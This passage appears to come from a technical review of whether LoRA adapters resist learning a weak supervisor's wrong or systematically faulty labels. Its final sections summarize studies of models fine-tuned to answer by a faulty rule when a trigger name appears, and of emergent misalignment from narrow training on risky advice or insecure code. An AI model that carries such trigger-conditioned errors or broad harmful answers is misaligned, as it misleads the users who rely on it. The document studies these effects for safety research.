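bits per question, or about 14,400 bits in total. A student that knew nothing about the task could store every label outright in 20,000 bits.

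A rank-1 adapter on all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers. At 2 bits each, they could hold roughly 6 million bits, about 400 times as many as it takes to store the error pattern. An adapter too small to hold the pattern would have fewer than about 7,200 trainable numbers, which is less than the 8,192 in a rank-1 correction to just one 4096 by 4096 matrix.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Steele's low-rank adapters fell short of memorizing the wrong labels. They covered only two attention matrices in each of DistilBERT's six layers, which comes to about 18,400 trainable numbers per unit of rank. The standard AG News training set has 120,000 articles. If 40 percent of the labels are changed at random to one of the other three topics, the error pattern takes about 190,000 bits to store. At 2 bits per number, a rank-2 adapter could hold about 74,000 bits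 and a rank-4 adapter about 147,000, which is too few, while a rank-32 adapter could hold more than a million. This estimate leaves out any output layer trained alongside the adapter and assumes that Steele used the whole training set, but it agrees well with the plot. Capacity was limited relative to the errors because the model was small, the adapters covered only attention matrices, and the dataset was large and had four classes, none of which is true of most weak-to-strong experiments.

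### From random tokens to labels

The 2-bit figure comes from memorizing random tokens, which differs from memorizing labels on natural text. A random sequence provides 704 bits to store in one place. The error pattern in the example above has only about 3.6 bits per wrong label, but to reproduce each label, the student must recognize the particular text it belongs to. If two texts are nearly identical and only one has a wrong label, the adapter has to distinguish them. Tan and colleagues also tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to an 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

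Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers from scratch to attach a random label to each short input, and estimated a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. The models and training differ from those in the random-sequence experiments, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the change from sequences to labels. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, 3 million trainable numbers would hold about 2.4 million bits, more than 150 times the number needed to store the error pattern.

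Results on phone numbers cast more doubt on the calculation. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on a single feedforward block of an 8-billion-parameter model to recall the phone number that went with each name. With ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter recalled 0.5 percent of the numbers exactly and a rank-64 adapter 59 percent, averaged over sets of roughly 250 to 8,000 numbers. The rank-1 adapter had about 55,000 trainable parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it should have held a few thousand phone numbers, but it evidently failed to recall almost all of the numbers even in the smallest sets. Exact recall is a strict measure, because one wrong digit counts as a failure, and an adapter spread over every layer might do much better. On Qwen3-8B, a rank-32 adapter recalled 99.5 percent. Still, an adapter may in practice store far less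 than its capacity in bits would allow.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, also found that lower-rank adapters store less. They tested phone numbers and false statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as that Paris is in Italy. In both cases, accuracy fell as they added more items to an adapter of fixed rank, and it fell earlier at lower ranks. Adapters could store the false statements, which are closer to wrong labels than phone numbers are because the student has to override an answer it already has.

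In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, limiting an adapter's capacity did not make it learn a rule instead of memorizing examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the formula 3x + 5y + 7, then tested it on number pairs from the training set and on new pairs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rank-1 adapter got 83 percent of the training pairs right and 19 percent of the new ones. At rank 2, the scores were 100 and 38 percent, and at rank 16 they were 100 and 41 percent. The smallest adapter did worst on both sets, although the formula takes far less space to store than 500 answers. Low rank alone therefore does not force a student to favor the general pattern, though a pretrained student may learn a familiar task more easily than this formula.

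### Memorization takes many passes

The capacity measurements needed very long training. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the 2.22-bit measurement took 16,000 steps of 64 sequences each on a training set of 3,200 sequences, or 320 passes over the data. Some runs on the small model made tens of thousands of passes. Weak-to-strong experiments usually make one to three.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar dependence on repetition when they trained whole models on made-up biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Thinking Machines, which cites the 2-bit figure, stresses that it describes how much a network can absorb with long enough training, not how fast it learns.

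Song and Ye measured the speed of memorization directly. Let f be the share of a model's capacity that a set of random labels would fill. The number of passes their models needed to fit 99 percent of the labels was about

12.1 × e^(11.1f)

for f between roughly 0.02 and 0.5. Filling half the capacity took around 3,000 passes. At the other extreme, with almost unlimited room, the formula still gives 12. If we apply it to 20,000 yes-or-no labels, using their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would need about 13 passes and a rank-8 adapter about 12. This stretches a formula for tiny models well beyond its evidence, and a large pretrained model may memorize much faster. But it illustrates why rank could make little difference when the adapter is nearly empty.

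The same experiments show that a model with enough capacity to memorize its training set need not do so. Song and Ye trained models on modular division, which follows a rule. Some models that could have memorized the whole training set learned to answer new questions as soon as they fitted the training questions. This happened when learning the rule was faster than memorizing an equal amount of random data. Larger models memorized faster and began to fit the training set before they could answer new questions. A student that already has most of the skills a task requires may learn the task much faster than it memorizes exceptions to it. Stopping training early would then favour the task over the exceptions, whatever the adapter's rank.

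Three passes can be enough for an adapter to memorize some information, however. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a rank-4 adapter on ordinary tasks for three passes. On 2,000 three-digit additions, it stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples, or a tenth of a bit per example, although it had 2.2 million trainable numbers. On another task, they planted eight-digit secrets containing 26.4 bits each. The adapter stored 4.5 bits on average of a secret that occurred once in the training set, and so came up three times in training. It stored 18.9 bits of one that came up 12 times in training.

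For comparison, raising a student's probability for a wrong label from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.3 bits. A few passes might therefore be enough to store some wrong labels, especially on distinctive texts. It is hard to estimate how many from the addition examples, because their labels were all correct and the model could fit most of them by learning to add.

The training method affected how much the adapter stored more than its limited capacity did. With reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model produces, the same adapter reached about the same accuracy on the additions but stored only about 57 bits specific to them. It stored none of the secrets, because it rarely or never produced them and so received almost no reward for them. This protection probably would not extend to yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, the student would often produce the wrong one, and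 a mistaken supervisor would reward it.

Steele also offers a theory of when memorization begins. In a simplified, linear model of training, an adapter learns clean patterns first and memorizes wrong labels later, switching at a time proportional to log(1/η)/σ_r, where σ_r is the strength of the weakest of the r strongest clean patterns. More noise (a larger η) makes the switch happen earlier, as expected. Steele adds that a lower rank delays the switch, and reports that memorization did begin earlier at higher ranks on AG News. But read literally, the formula implies the opposite, because a lower-rank adapter leaves out the weaker patterns, so its σ_r is larger and it switches sooner. The theorem therefore does not explain the AG News observation, though the observation may well be right.

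### When low ranks fall behind

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. The researchers trained for one pass over large datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, and tried a range of learning rates for each rank. At the start of training, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that they worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. The curves were close because LoRA divides its correction by the rank, r. A rank-r correction is the sum of r rank-1 corrections, so dividing by r turns it into an average. Each of the r parts has the same expected first update, so the average does too, whatever the rank. A short run may therefore end before rank has had much effect.

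Later in training, high-rank adapters continued to match full fine-tuning, while lower-rank ones fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling, but they learned less efficiently. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw something similar when training models to write clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, ranks 1 and 4 began to trail full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. The datasets in these experiments contain far more to learn than 20,000 yes-or-no labels. The experiments also measured how well a student learns useful material, which suggests that an adapter with too little capacity would fail to learn some of that material as well as any errors.

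Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the factor may be nearer 15. An experimenter who uses one learning rate for both methods in a noisy-label experiment will probably train the LoRA student too slowly. The student will then memorize fewer wrong labels, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute this to low rank. Steele's language experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is common for full fine-tuning of models like DistilBERT but low for LoRA, so slow training may have contributed to the shortfall at ranks 2 and 4.

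The choice of which layers to adapt can have a similar effect. In the Thinking Machines experiments, attention-only adapters learned more slowly even on small datasets that they had enough capacity to fit. The researchers suggest that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how learning from one example changes the model's predictions on others, and most of a transformer's parameters are in its feedforward layers. Comparing attention-only LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore changes learning speed as well as rank.

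Capacity could matter more when a supervisor writes answers instead of choosing between yes and no. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing a typical language dataset would take at most about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, 20,000 answers of 300 tokens each would contain up to 6 million bits, about as much as a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold. An adapter that small might be unable to store every answer word for word. But the 6 million bits include the supervisor's correct statements, writing style and mistakes, and a limit on the total does not determine which of these the student would leave out.

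## What happens when adapters are trained on deliberately corrupted labels?

After many passes over randomly corrupted labels, LoRA students usually score well above fully fine-tuned ones, but the two reach about the same peak accuracy during training. Most of LoRA's advantage comes from losing less accuracy after that peak, so stopping full fine-tuning early would close much of the gap. The advantage is also smaller when the errors depend on the input, as a real supervisor's errors usually do.

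Researchers corrupt labels on purpose so that they know exactly which ones are wrong. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) used this method in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT, an older language model suited to classifying text. Most of their experiments used BERT-base, which has about 110 million weights, and two datasets, SST-5 and BANKING77. SST-5 contains sentences from film reviews in five classes, from very negative to very positive. BANKING77 contains short questions from bank customers, sorted into 77 classes by what the customer wants.

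The LoRA students had rank-4 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer. Kim and colleagues tested three other methods that train only a small part of the model. BitFit trains the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Prompt tuning trains 20 extra input vectors at each layer. The third method trains bottleneck adapters, which are small networks placed between the frozen layers.

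### Three ways to corrupt a label

Symmetric noise replaces a label with one of the other classes, chosen at random. If 60 percent of SST-5 labels are corrupted, a very negative sentence has a 40 percent chance of keeping its correct label and a 15 percent chance of getting each wrong one. The correct label remains the most common one for every kind of sentence, so a student can learn it even though most labels are wrong. This would be impossible on yes-or-no questions, where 60 percent noise would make the wrong answer more common.

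Asymmetric noise also picks examples at random, but it always changes their labels to the next class, so every corrupted "negative" might become "neutral". A student can learn which wrong label replaces each correct one, but not which examples are corrupted. At 40 percent noise, the correct label outnumbers the single wrong one in each class by only 60 to 40.

To produce instance-dependent noise, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the correct labels and found its two highest-scoring classes for each example. They then changed some labels to the second-highest class, with a higher probability the closer the two scores were. The resulting errors are plausible and fall mostly on ambiguous examples. Instance-dependent noise resembles a real supervisor's mistakes more than the other two types do, and it is partly systematic.

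### LoRA against full fine-tuning

With correct labels, full fine-tuning and LoRA were almost equally accurate, scoring 53.4 and 53.6 percent on SST-5 and 92.9 and 93.0 percent on BANKING77. For each student trained on corrupted labels, Kim and colleagues report peak accuracy, which is the best test accuracy at any point in training, and final accuracy, which is the average over the last few of 20 passes. The test labels were always correct.

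| Dataset | Wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, peak / final | LoRA, peak / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 40% symmetric | 50.6 / 42.9 | 50.2 / 47.5 |
| SST-5 | 60% symmetric | 47.9 / 35.5 | 48.2 / 46.1 |
| SST-5 | 40% asymmetric | 46.1 / 37.4 | 47.2 / 41.8 |
| SST-5 | 40% instance-dependent | 49.0 / 43.9 | 49.1 / 46.9 |
| SST-5 | 60% instance-dependent | 44.8 / 38.9 | 44.2 / 39.8 |
| BANKING77 | 40% symmetric | 84.3 / 72.6 | 86.8 / 85.8 |
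| BANKING77 | 60% symmetric | 78.2 / 58.5 | 81.9 / 77.5 |
| BANKING77 | 40% asymmetric | 66.9 / 54.6 | 64.5 / 61.8 |

At 60 percent symmetric noise, LoRA was 10.6 points ahead on SST-5 and 19 points ahead on BANKING77. At 20 percent, a more realistic error rate for a supervisor, its lead was 2.5 points on SST-5 and 4.9 on BANKING77.

The lead was smaller when errors depended on the input. On SST-5, it fell from 4.6 points with symmetric noise to 3.0 with instance-dependent noise at the 40 percent rate, and from 10.6 to 0.9 at the 60 percent rate. A student can partly predict instance-dependent errors from the text, so it can fit them with less memorization. Unsurprisingly, both students' peaks also fell at the 60 percent rate. The wrong class must have been the more likely label for many ambiguous sentences, so a student that learned the labels' pattern perfectly would have misclassified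 them.

Differences of less than a point mean little here. Kim and colleagues averaged their own method's results over ten runs, but they don't report the number of runs or the spread for the other methods.

The learning rates look fair. Kim and colleagues tried five for each method, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 for LoRA and the other small updates and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. That tenfold difference matches Thinking Machines' recommendation. However, every student trained for 20 passes over the data, and the best number of passes may differ between methods.

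### Would stopping early do as well?

Kim and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 18 noisy settings, including some with a larger BERT and two further datasets. LoRA's final accuracy was higher in all 18, by an average of 7.1 points. Its peak accuracy was higher in nine and lower in nine, and on average only 0.2 points higher. In 17 of the 18 settings, stopping full fine-tuning at its peak would have produced a more accurate student than training LoRA for all 20 passes.

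Symmetric noise on BANKING77 is an exception that early stopping doesn't explain. LoRA's peak there was 2.5 points higher than full fine-tuning's at 40 percent noise and 3.7 points higher at 60 percent.

It can also be hard to know when to stop. The peaks come from the correctly labelled test set, which someone relying on a weak supervisor would not have. If the supervisor's errors are random, held-out weak labels can take its place. Suppose a share η of the labels on yes-or-no questions is wrong at random. A student with true accuracy a then agrees with a share

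(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)

of them. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, raising the student's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent raises its agreement from 68 to 74 percent. Agreement therefore peaks when accuracy does, although the smaller differences make the peak harder to find. If the supervisor's errors follow a rule, agreement also rises as the student learns the rule, so it could point to the wrong moment. LoRA is more forgiving of a badly chosen stopping point. At 60 percent symmetric noise on SST-5, it lost 2.1 points between its peak and the end of training, while full fine-tuning lost 12.4.

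Weak-to-strong experiments usually make only one to three passes over the training data, which leaves less memorization for LoRA to prevent. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small text-generating model, for three passes to classify 10,000 reviews as positive or negative, with 40 percent of the labels flipped. The flips targeted examples with a large influence on the model, which did more damage than random flips. Full fine-tuning reached 75.5 percent and LoRA 73.9. The 1.6-point difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign of a LoRA advantage in a short run.

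*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) tested early stopping across adapter ranks. The main experiments trained DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on 5,000 images in 100 classes, with 20 percent symmetric label noise. After 40 passes through the data, rank 1 had the lowest test loss and rank 64 the highest, a difference of 0.53. Ma then used 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each rank. This reduced the difference between the best and worst ranks to 0.16. Ranks 1, 8, 192 and 384 had the same chosen learning rate, but their best stopping points came after 12, 10, 3 and 3 passes respectively. A low rank therefore mostly let the model train longer before further training made it worse, although rank 1 remained slightly better than the others.

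Even this effect of rank on speed depends on how the adapter is set up. In the main experiments, Ma did not divide the correction by its rank, so high-rank adapters could change faster. With the standard division by rank, test loss differed little between ranks after 40 passes, because the high-rank adapters had barely begun to fit all the labels. Across 175 runs with noisy labels, how closely the student fitted its training labels predicted its test loss much better than adapter rank did (rank correlations of −0.86 and 0.40).

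Rank 1 also had the lowest test loss when every label was correct. Its advantage on these images therefore comes partly from a general resistance to overfitting a small dataset, which helps more when some labels are wrong.

### Why students learn the correct patterns first

Early stopping works because students tend to learn the pattern in the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones. In Steele's linear model of training, each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. Examples with correct labels tend to pull in similar directions, so their pulls add up and the student learns their pattern first. Random wrong labels pull in many different directions, so their pulls mostly cancel out.

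If σ is the strength of a direction that the correct examples share and γ is the learning rate, the student's movement in that direction after training time t grows in proportion to

e^(γσt)

so the student learns the strongest shared patterns first. As it fits them, the correct examples pull less and the wrong labels start to matter. The changeover comes at the time given earlier, proportional to log(1/η)/σ_r, where η is the share of wrong labels and σ_r is the strength of the weakest clean pattern that the adapter uses. Before half that time, training mainly reduces the loss on correct labels, and after twice that time, it mainly fits wrong ones. The theorem does not say which dominates in between. Raising the noise from 20 to 40 percent would reduce log(1/η) from 1.61 to 0.92 and so bring the changeover forward by 43 percent, if nothing else changed.

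The result assumes that the student stays close enough to its starting point for its behaviour to be roughly linear in the weights, that the shared patterns differ clearly in strength, and that the wrong labels have no direction in common. A supervisor that marks every fluent answer as correct would violate the last assumption, because its errors would share a direction. The student could then learn those errors as early as it learns the correct labels.

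The derivation also has a gap because it sets the noise's growth rate to σ_r, the strength of a clean pattern, even though the argument depends on the noise being much weaker than that. Rank affects the changeover only through σ_r, so the theorem gives no sound reason to expect LoRA to start memorizing later than full fine-tuning.

In practice, adapters do seem to fit the correct labels before the corrupted ones. Steele trained a rank-8 adapter on news articles with 30 percent symmetric label noise. The loss on correctly labelled articles fell quickly, while the loss on the mislabelled articles levelled off and fell only later. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) saw the same order in *Weed Out, Then Harvest* when they trained a LoRA adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model.

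However, this order is not specific to LoRA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* traces the idea to 2020 work by Liu and colleagues on neural networks in general. It also describes a study by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT first fitted the data, then settled, and only later memorized the noise. This order explains why both of Kim and colleagues' students reached good peaks, but not why LoRA declined more slowly afterwards.

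Steele cannot answer that question either, because the paper has no full fine-tuning baseline and leaves the comparison to future work. The paper credits Biderman and colleagues with observing that LoRA resists label noise better than full fine-tuning. But their experiments, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes them, covered continued pretraining and instruction tuning and did not test the effect of wrong labels.

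### Limited capacity or slower learning?

Kim and colleagues' adapters probably had enough capacity to store all the wrong labels, even though the researchers attribute LoRA's robustness to its limited capacity. A rank-4 adapter on two matrices in each of BERT-base's 12 layers has about 147,000 trainable numbers. SST-5 has 8,544 training sentences. At 60 percent symmetric noise, a student that already predicts the correct labels needs about 2.2 bits per sentence to store which labels are wrong and which classes replaced them, or about 18,500 bits in total. At 2 bits per trainable number, the adapter could store almost 300,000 bits. Even at 0.53 bits per number, the lowest figure that Tan and colleagues measured for an attention-only adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it could store about four times as much as it needed to.

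Slower memorization is a more likely explanation. The adapters covered only attention matrices, and Thinking Machines found that such adapters learn more slowly even when they have enough capacity.

Methods that train few parameters are not all equally robust to corrupted labels. LoRA trained about 0.11 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning, BitFit 0.08, prompt tuning 0.02 and bottleneck adapters 0.46. At 60 percent symmetric noise on SST-5, bottleneck adapters finished at 38.1 percent accuracy, not far above full fine-tuning, while BitFit reached 43.5, prompt tuning 45.7 and LoRA 46.1, the best result. But on TREC, a dataset of questions in six classes, LoRA finished at 77.2 percent and BitFit at 91.9, although their peak accuracies differed by less than three points.

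Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, likewise found that LoRA memorizes much less of its training text than full fine-tuning does. Their result supports the claim that LoRA memorizes less in practice, but it doesn't show what LoRA does with wrong labels, because they were studying whether an attacker could extract the text.

Kim and colleagues also report that when 60 percent of the labels were wrong, LoRA and the other small updates fitted the correctly labelled examples much less closely than when trained on those examples alone. They conclude that noise interferes more with learning when capacity is limited, and they designed a method in which examples with suspect labels bypass the adapter.

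Some of this poorer fit comes from not memorizing. A student that learned the pattern in the noisy labels perfectly but memorized nothing would give each correct label a probability of 40 percent, for a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, on those examples. It could get below that only by memorizing which labels were correct, so a high loss on correct labels does not by itself show that a student has learned the task badly.

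Test accuracy is better evidence that LoRA has a drawback. On BANKING77 with asymmetric noise, LoRA's peak test accuracy was lower than full fine-tuning's at all three noise rates, by 0.7, 0.4 and 2.4 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's difficulty in learning the correctly labeled examples. The first two differences are small, but the third suggests that when the correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one, a student restricted to LoRA may learn less from the correct labels as well as from the wrong ones.

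### Larger models

Ma also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 5,000 news articles with 20 percent symmetric noise. The LoRA students had adapters on the query, key and value matrices, three of the attention matrices, in the last six layers. For comparison, Ma trained every weight in the same matrices, so the two methods changed the same parts of the model. All students also trained a new output layer. These are the averages of three runs after 20 passes:

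| What was trained | Training labels fitted | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 80.3% | 85.4% | 0.494 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 80.7% | 85.8% | 0.483 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 0.502 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 100% | 83.0% | 0.538 |
| LoRA, rank 1,075 | 100% | 87.0% | 0.457 |
| Every weight in the same matrices | 100% | 87.2% | 0.422 |

Only 80 percent of the labels were correct, so the rank-8 student must have fitted at least 49 percent of the wrong ones. A rank in the usual range did not prevent memorization, and the student did worse than one with no adapter. A student with every weight trained fitted all the wrong labels and still had the lowest test loss. This resembles the harmless memorization that Wu and Sahai prove possible for linear classifiers.

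The lowest ranks may have been at a disadvantage. Ma tried several learning rates for full training and for some high ranks, but did not choose a separate learning rate for any rank below 448. Rank 1 barely improved on training the output layer alone, so it may have trained too slowly.

On the image classifiers, by contrast, rank 1 had a lower test loss than full training of the same matrices on three of four models. The difference was 0.40 on DeiT-Tiny. Ma also trained DeiT-Tiny on human-annotated labels, about 40 percent of which were wrong. Test accuracy was 52.9 percent at rank 1 and 48.0 percent at rank 64. That experiment had no full-training baseline, but it suggests that a very low rank can help with human errors as well as artificial ones.

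Other experiments on large language models measure how much wrong labels harm LoRA students, but do not compare them with full fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports three runs of LoRA on Llama-2-7B that differed only in their random seed. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the runs scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent on yes-or-no sentiment questions, against about 94 percent with correct labels. The adapters had rank 32 and covered both attention and feedforward layers. With this much variation, a single run could suggest either that label noise does not affect LoRA or that it severely reduces accuracy.

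Yuan and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results of five runs. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy was 97.0 percent with correct labels, 86.4 percent with 20 percent symmetric noise and 64.6 percent with 40 percent noise. If we treat the noisy labels as coming from supervisors that are 80 and 60 percent accurate, the PGR is 0.38 and 0.12 respectively. On TREC, which has six classes, the student still scored 90.2 percent when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. Random errors seem to be much more harmful when there are only two possible answers, as in most weak-to-strong experiments.

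Yuan and colleagues' instance-dependent noise resembles a weak supervisor's errors. They trained a small neural network on the task, then relabeled examples it got wrong with its own answers. With 20 percent of the SST-2 labels corrupted this way, the LoRA student scored 83.9 percent, 2.5 points lower than with random errors. On AG News, it scored 91.6 percent with the small network's errors and 91.5 percent with random ones.

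## Can a low-rank adapter learn a supervisor's systematic mistakes?

A low-rank adapter can learn a supervisor's systematic mistakes. In an experiment on 12 datasets, it learned them about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning did. A low rank makes a student keep the strongest patterns in its labels, whether or not those patterns are correct. The experiments on corrupted labels hinted at this, because LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning shrank when the errors depended on the input.

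### Truth, rule and noise in a linear model

Suppose a linear student predicts 100 outputs from 100 inputs, so its weights form a 100 by 100 matrix. The inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, each with variance 1). The student trains on 10,000 examples whose labels are the sum of the truth, a supervisor's rule and noise. The truth depends on one direction in the input and affects one direction in the output, with strength 1. The rule has the same form, but its input and output directions are at right angles to the truth's and its strength is 0.5. The noise has variance 1 in every output.

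With no limit on rank, the best fit to the labels is ordinary least squares. The best fit of rank r keeps only the r strongest directions of the least-squares solution. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, explains why. A rank-r student's squared error on its labels is the least-squares error plus the squared distance between its predictions and the least-squares predictions. The student can reduce only the second part, and keeping the r strongest directions reduces it the most. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (2026) proves the result from a 1936 theorem by Eckart and Young on approximating a matrix with one of lower rank.

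We measure the student's error as its squared difference from the truth, summed over the outputs and averaged over new inputs. In the unrestricted fit, noise gives each of the 10,000 weights an average squared error of 1/10,000, or 1 in total. The rule adds 0.5² = 0.25, so the error is 1.25. A rank-2 fit keeps the truth and the rule, because the strongest direction in the noise has a strength of only about 0.2. By the formula r(d + k − r), this fit has 396 degrees of freedom instead of 10,000, so noise contributes about 0.04 and the error is 0.29. A rank-1 fit keeps only the truth, and its error is 0.02.

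The ranking changes if the rule is stronger than the truth:

| Fit | Error if the rule has strength 0.5 | Error if the rule has strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank 1 | 0.02 | 3.27 |
| Rank 2 | 0.29 | 2.29 |
| Rank 8 | about 0.5 | about 2.5 |
| Unrestricted | 1.25 | 3.25 |

At strength 1.5, the rank-1 student learns the rule behind the supervisor's mistakes instead of the correct answers. It does slightly worse than the unrestricted student and much worse than a student that ignores the supervisor's labels.

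Even when the truth is stronger than the rule, someone who chose the rank by testing on held-out weak labels would choose rank 2 and keep the rule. The rank-2 student predicts both patterns in those labels, while the rank-1 student misses the rule, which adds 0.25 to its error. Increasing the data to 100,000 examples reduces the noise in the unrestricted fit from 1 to 0.1, but the rule still adds 0.25.

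The example also favors low rank because it gives the truth and the rule separate outputs. A yes-or-no task has only one output, so the weights form a single column, which always has rank 1. A rank-1 student can then fit the sum of the truth and the rule exactly. With the same strengths and 10,000 examples, its error is 0.25 from the rule and 0.01 from noise at any rank. The grader who marks fluent answers as correct creates a similar problem, since truth and fluency both make the student more likely to answer "yes". Inside a transformer, the two could still occupy different directions, but even a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 224 pairs of directions to use.

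Burns and colleagues found the same difference between random and systematic errors using a real model's features, with no limit on rank. They trained linear classifiers on features that a GPT-4-family model computed for science questions. The supervisors used only some of these features. The student used all of them, so it could imitate any supervisor perfectly, and it barely improved on its supervisors. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, it was much more accurate than those labels. When they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the noise and kept the supervisor's mistakes, like the rank-2 student in the example.

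### Models trained to err by a rule

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether LoRA can learn a systematic error. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and labeled each set twice, once correctly and once by a faulty rule. The rule for addition questions accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The rule for product reviews labels a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Another rule treats the largest city in a region as its capital.

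Mallen and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the attention and feedforward layers of eight pretrained models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion weights. The training label was correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and faulty when "Bob" appeared. This produced 96 "quirky" models in all.

The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations in each model's last layer to see how far the models had adopted the rules. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained on Alice's labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 against the truth, while one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.53.

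Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning on all but the largest model. The scores were 0.88 and 0.52, a gap of 0.36 between Alice and Bob, compared with 0.34 with LoRA. If a rank-8 adapter limited learning of the faulty rules, Bob's score with LoRA should have stayed much closer to Alice's.

Pretraining can hardly have favoured some of the rules. On subtraction, where the faulty answer again has a first digit one too high, the scores were 0.90 for Alice and 0.37 for Bob. On squaring, they were 0.82 and 0.26. Scores below 0.5 mean that Bob's probe usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

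Two rules had little effect. Bob scored 0.89 on capitals, compared with Alice's 0.93, and both scored 0.64 on book authorship. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these faulty labels were hard for the models to learn, much as strong students sometimes fail to learn a weak supervisor's errors. For capitals, a simpler explanation may be that a region's capital is often its largest city, so Bob's labels would often be correct.

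In weak-to-strong training, unlike in this experiment, nothing in the prompt marks which labels follow the rule, which could make the rule harder to pick out. On the other hand, a weak supervisor's student never trains on a correct label where the supervisor is wrong, whereas a quirky model also trains on Alice's correct labels.

The quirky models still represented the correct answers internally. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts scored almost as well as one trained in Alice's. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and used them on Bob's hard ones. On average, the probes recovered 56 percent of the gap between Bob's and Alice's scores after LoRA and 53 percent after full fine-tuning, and LoRA was ahead for seven of the nine probing methods. Mallen and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have a useful regularizing effect. The small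 difference gives the anchor claim a little support, since LoRA may leave more of the student's knowledge readable even when its answers follow the supervisor's rule.

### Broad misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Even a single rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour on questions unlike any it trained on. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with one rank-1 adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set out to reproduce their result in *An Emergent Mirage*.

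They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. A rank-1 adapter on a model of that size has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters. They then asked eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another language model rate the answers for alignment and coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply with both kinds of adapter.

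However, about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to remove the behaviour, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. An adapter can evidently learn surface features such as length along with the advice, so these experiments show that a tiny update can cause broad misbehaviour, but not that it always will.

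Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B for one pass on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and how often it wrote insecure code:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
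|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

In the main comparison, rank-32 LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time, while full fine-tuning on the same data did so 0.3 percent of the time. Lowering the rank therefore made the model less likely to learn the fault in its training data and more likely to learn a broader and worse misalignment.

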